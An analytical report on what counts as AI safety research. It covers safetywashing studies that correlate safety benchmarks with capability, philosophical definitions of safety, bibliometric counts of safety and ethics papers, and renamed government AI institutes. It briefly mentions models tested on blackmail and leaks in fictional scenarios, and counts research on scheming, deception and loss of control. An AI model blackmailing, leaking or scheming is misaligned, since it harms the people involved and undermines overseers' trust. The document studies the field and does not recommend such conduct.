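Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme, one of the new funders, supported Kasirzadeh's contribution to the review, which argues that safety is a broad field. This does not suggest that the funder chose the conclusion, but funding such work is one way a new funder can affect what "safety" means without defining it.

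The engineering research that NSF funded under its safety programme is the most likely case of relabelling among grants. To check for relabelling among papers, an analyst could count how many abstracts in the tracker's reliability class mention safety each year. A steep rise after 2022, with little change in the problems studied, would be strong evidence of relabelling.

### Safety scores that follow capability

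A more serious charge is that some work called safety research only makes models more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this problem in *Safetywashing*, a term they used for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction.

Their method had three steps:

1. They collected models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics and medical exam questions, and rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
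2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This one number captured 71% of the variation among 26 chat models.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the order is identical, and 0% means that the rankings are unrelated.

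Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40% as low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Two common measures of how well models satisfy human preferences had about as high a correlation with capability. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions, had a correlation of 78.7%, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had 62.1%. Their correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same. Around half of the safety benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined had a high correlation with capability.

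If a company can raise a safety score by training a larger model, it will probably train that model for commercial reasons, so outside research aimed at the score adds little. Counting such research as safety research would lower the existential-risk share by adding work that does not make AI safer than it would otherwise have been.

But a benchmark with a high correlation may still be relevant to safety. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, which is a gain even if it comes from scale. They also accept that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. They did not compare newcomers with established researchers. One of the main subjects they criticized was alignment with human preferences, which existential-risk researchers had long supported, so the criticism applies to the older agenda too.

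Later studies make the correlations look less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models' scores on R-Judge correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge when safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but at only 0.16 when the score was how often models recognised safe records as safe. That second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested. Whether a benchmark looks like a capability test can therefore depend on the metric and the models.

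A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.690 on R-Judge's headline metric. That is more than five of the 21 models with usable results scored, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A researcher could therefore raise this score without improving capability or safety.

More capable models can also be less safe. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models with more general knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not. On this view, safety is partly a judgement about potential harm that no performance test can settle.

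Averaging several benchmarks does not solve the problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that eight safety benchmarks measure different abilities, so an average gives extra weight to whatever several similar tests measure.

Estimators should therefore not exclude a whole subject because of one correlation. Excluding all alignment training as disguised capability research would remove 457 papers, 20% of the tracker's total. The existential-risk share could then rise or fall, depending on who wrote them. A better rule would exclude individual projects whose only claimed safety benefit is a higher score on a test that larger models pass anyway.

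### Whether safety should cover every harm

Some philosophers want to define safety more broadly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition, which they call the Safety Conception, includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy as well as extinction.

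They contrast it with two narrower ideas. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards and estimates how likely they are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on alignment and many proposals for regulation, even when they aim to prevent harm. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's view of AI safety as an extension of ordinary technological safety is close to the Engineering Conception.

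Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but speak and act as if the field were narrower. They trace the catastrophic meaning to the earliest uses of the phrase "AI safety". They also quote a broad definition from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda about unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. So both meanings were in use years before the newcomers arrived.

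They argue that the broad meaning explains what the field's typical projects have in common, since work on deception and work on bias both try to prevent harm. They also argue that it should help to reduce harm in practice. A field's boundaries influence who collaborates, who receives funding and whom politicians consult, so a narrow boundary could exclude people who know how to prevent serious harm.

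Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that such a broad definition would not include everything, because it leaves out a lot of ethical work on AI. Research on whether a government may legitimately use an algorithm, on justice for people AI has already harmed, or on using AI to help people flourish need not aim to reduce harm.

A donor worried about extinction could object that one label for all this work hides how much of it addresses the survival of humanity, which is what the donor most needs to know. The total also includes research on lending algorithms, for example. Harding and Kirk-Giannini nevertheless reject any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risk, even as a compromise under another name. They would rather judge every project on its merits.

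That standard does not require equal funding for every kind of harm. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely and that research can reduce the risk could accept the Safety Conception and still give nearly all the money to existential-risk work. The disagreement is about whether the two groups can learn enough from each other to justify sharing a field, and whether extinction would still get enough attention if they did.

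The proposal is about how people should use the word, so it does not show that newcomers have changed how people do use it. It would also be awkward as a counting rule. In the earlier table of ten invented projects, it would include the study of fairness in lending. A strict reading could exclude the team that interprets image classifiers out of scientific interest, because that team does not aim to prevent harm.

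### How often safety papers mention harm to people

Silva and Oduro's results suggest that published safety research has not moved towards this broader meaning. They recorded whether each abstract mentioned, even in one sentence, any harm that AI causes to people or social groups. Only 246 of the 2,182 safety abstracts did (11%), compared with 3,286 of the 4,226 ethics abstracts (78%).

The proportion was almost the same before and after the newcomers arrived, at 10.6% for 2020 to 2022 and 11.3% for 2023 to 2025. If many of them had come to work on discrimination or privacy and called it safety, the proportion should have risen. The steady figure suggests that they mostly took up existing technical problems.

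The classification rules partly determined this result. Silva and Oduro classified research on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They also did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so an abstract that warned of human extinction could be recorded as mentioning no such harm. They chose a narrow definition of safety because they wanted to study the meaning companies had adopted.

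The earlier figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 160 safety papers from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 17 mentioned harm to people, so the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 7% to 16%. A modest change since then would not be detectable.

One of their checks depends less on how they drew the line between safety and ethics. They recorded the terms used for racial harm in the abstracts of 254 papers on race, and only three abstracts used the language of safety. This is further evidence that researchers who study discrimination had not started to call it a safety issue, at least in their abstracts.

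The other 89% of safety papers cannot all be counted as papers about extinction. Silva and Oduro found that control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risks together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. More than a third of the safety abstracts describe no harm. Silva and Oduro's definition of safety centres on catastrophic risk, but most of the papers that meet it are about how models work, how to attack them and how to train them.

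The newcomers may thus have adopted the older agenda's methods without accepting the reasons behind it. Almost 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, and about 1% study people. Such papers provide little evidence of their authors' motives.

Silva and Oduro are more critical. They argue that a field that claims to protect humanity neglects harms to Black people, and that its growing influence could make this neglect the norm for evaluating AI. A defender of the narrower meaning could reply that ethics research already covers these harms and has not shrunk. Ethics papers at the same conferences grew from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and stayed between 5% and 7% of all accepted papers. But safety overtook ethics in 2025, and governments and companies may pay more attention to the larger field.

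### How separate safety and ethics researchers are

If the newcomers had merged safety with ethics, more people from the two fields should be writing papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped these collaborations at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

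They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. By this measure, 45% of the papers were purely about safety, 46% purely about ethics and 9% mixed. They scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers, and linked any two authors who had written a paper together.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. The figures for the two fields were lower, at 73.5% for safety and 68% for ethics, so the overall figure probably also includes collaborations between two mixed authors. The 73.5% figure is the better measure of how often safety researchers work with each other.

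They also measured how many steps it takes to get from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher through shared co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of these pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were randomly assigned within the same network. The two groups are therefore modestly further apart than they would be by chance.

Their claim that contact between the fields depends on a few people is less convincing. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, but the share was still 53% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. Removing the 50 best-connected authors cut that share to 13%, compared with 14% under random labels. Most of this dependence exists because a few prolific authors connect the whole network, and it has little to do with a division between safety and ethics.

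The results may also miss many of the newcomers. Roytburg and Miller kept the network dense enough to analyse by excluding anyone with only one paper in the collection, which removed 78% of the authors. Someone who entered the field in 2024 is much more likely to have a single paper than someone who started in 2018. Of the remaining authors, 51% were mixed, so many established researchers had used the vocabulary of both fields even if they rarely co-wrote papers between them.

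The main network figures pool all six years, so they show separation but not whether it grew or shrank. A better test of the newcomers' effect would be to repeat the analysis separately for 2020 to 2022 and 2023 to 2025, and to include single-paper authors in a simpler count of collaborations. The safety group would still include a lot of general robustness research.

### What governments and companies mean by safety

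Official uses of the word "safety" have changed too, but mostly for political reasons. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute described its purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI", which Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote as an example of a broad meaning of the word. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new remit emphasised voluntary standards, American competitiveness and tests for national-security risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

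The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Both governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes but kept catastrophic misuse in the remit. The British change moved away from the broad meaning of "safety" that Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. Official interest in misaligned AI continued, as the British institute launched the Alignment Project five months later. Its earlier Systemic Safety Grants had focused more on AI's effects on society. The order of these schemes fits a real change of priorities, but three grant programmes are too few to prove one.

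Neither renaming is good evidence that new researchers or foundations changed the meaning of safety. Ministers and officials made these decisions and had their own reasons to favour security and growth. The effect on researchers could still be large, because an institute's remit determines which projects it can fund.

Companies' official definitions of safety are also narrow. According to Silva and Oduro, the safety frameworks of leading developers converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The two exceptions they name are Nvidia's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts, is broader than most company frameworks and covers malicious use, malfunctions and effects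 on society as a whole.

Schmidt Sciences dropped "safety" from its programme's title just as its calls moved closer to existential-risk research. Someone estimating the existential-risk share could therefore miss the 2026 call by searching only for programmes with "safety" in their names, while a search for "safe" would find the NSF programme, which includes many projects on robots and vehicles.
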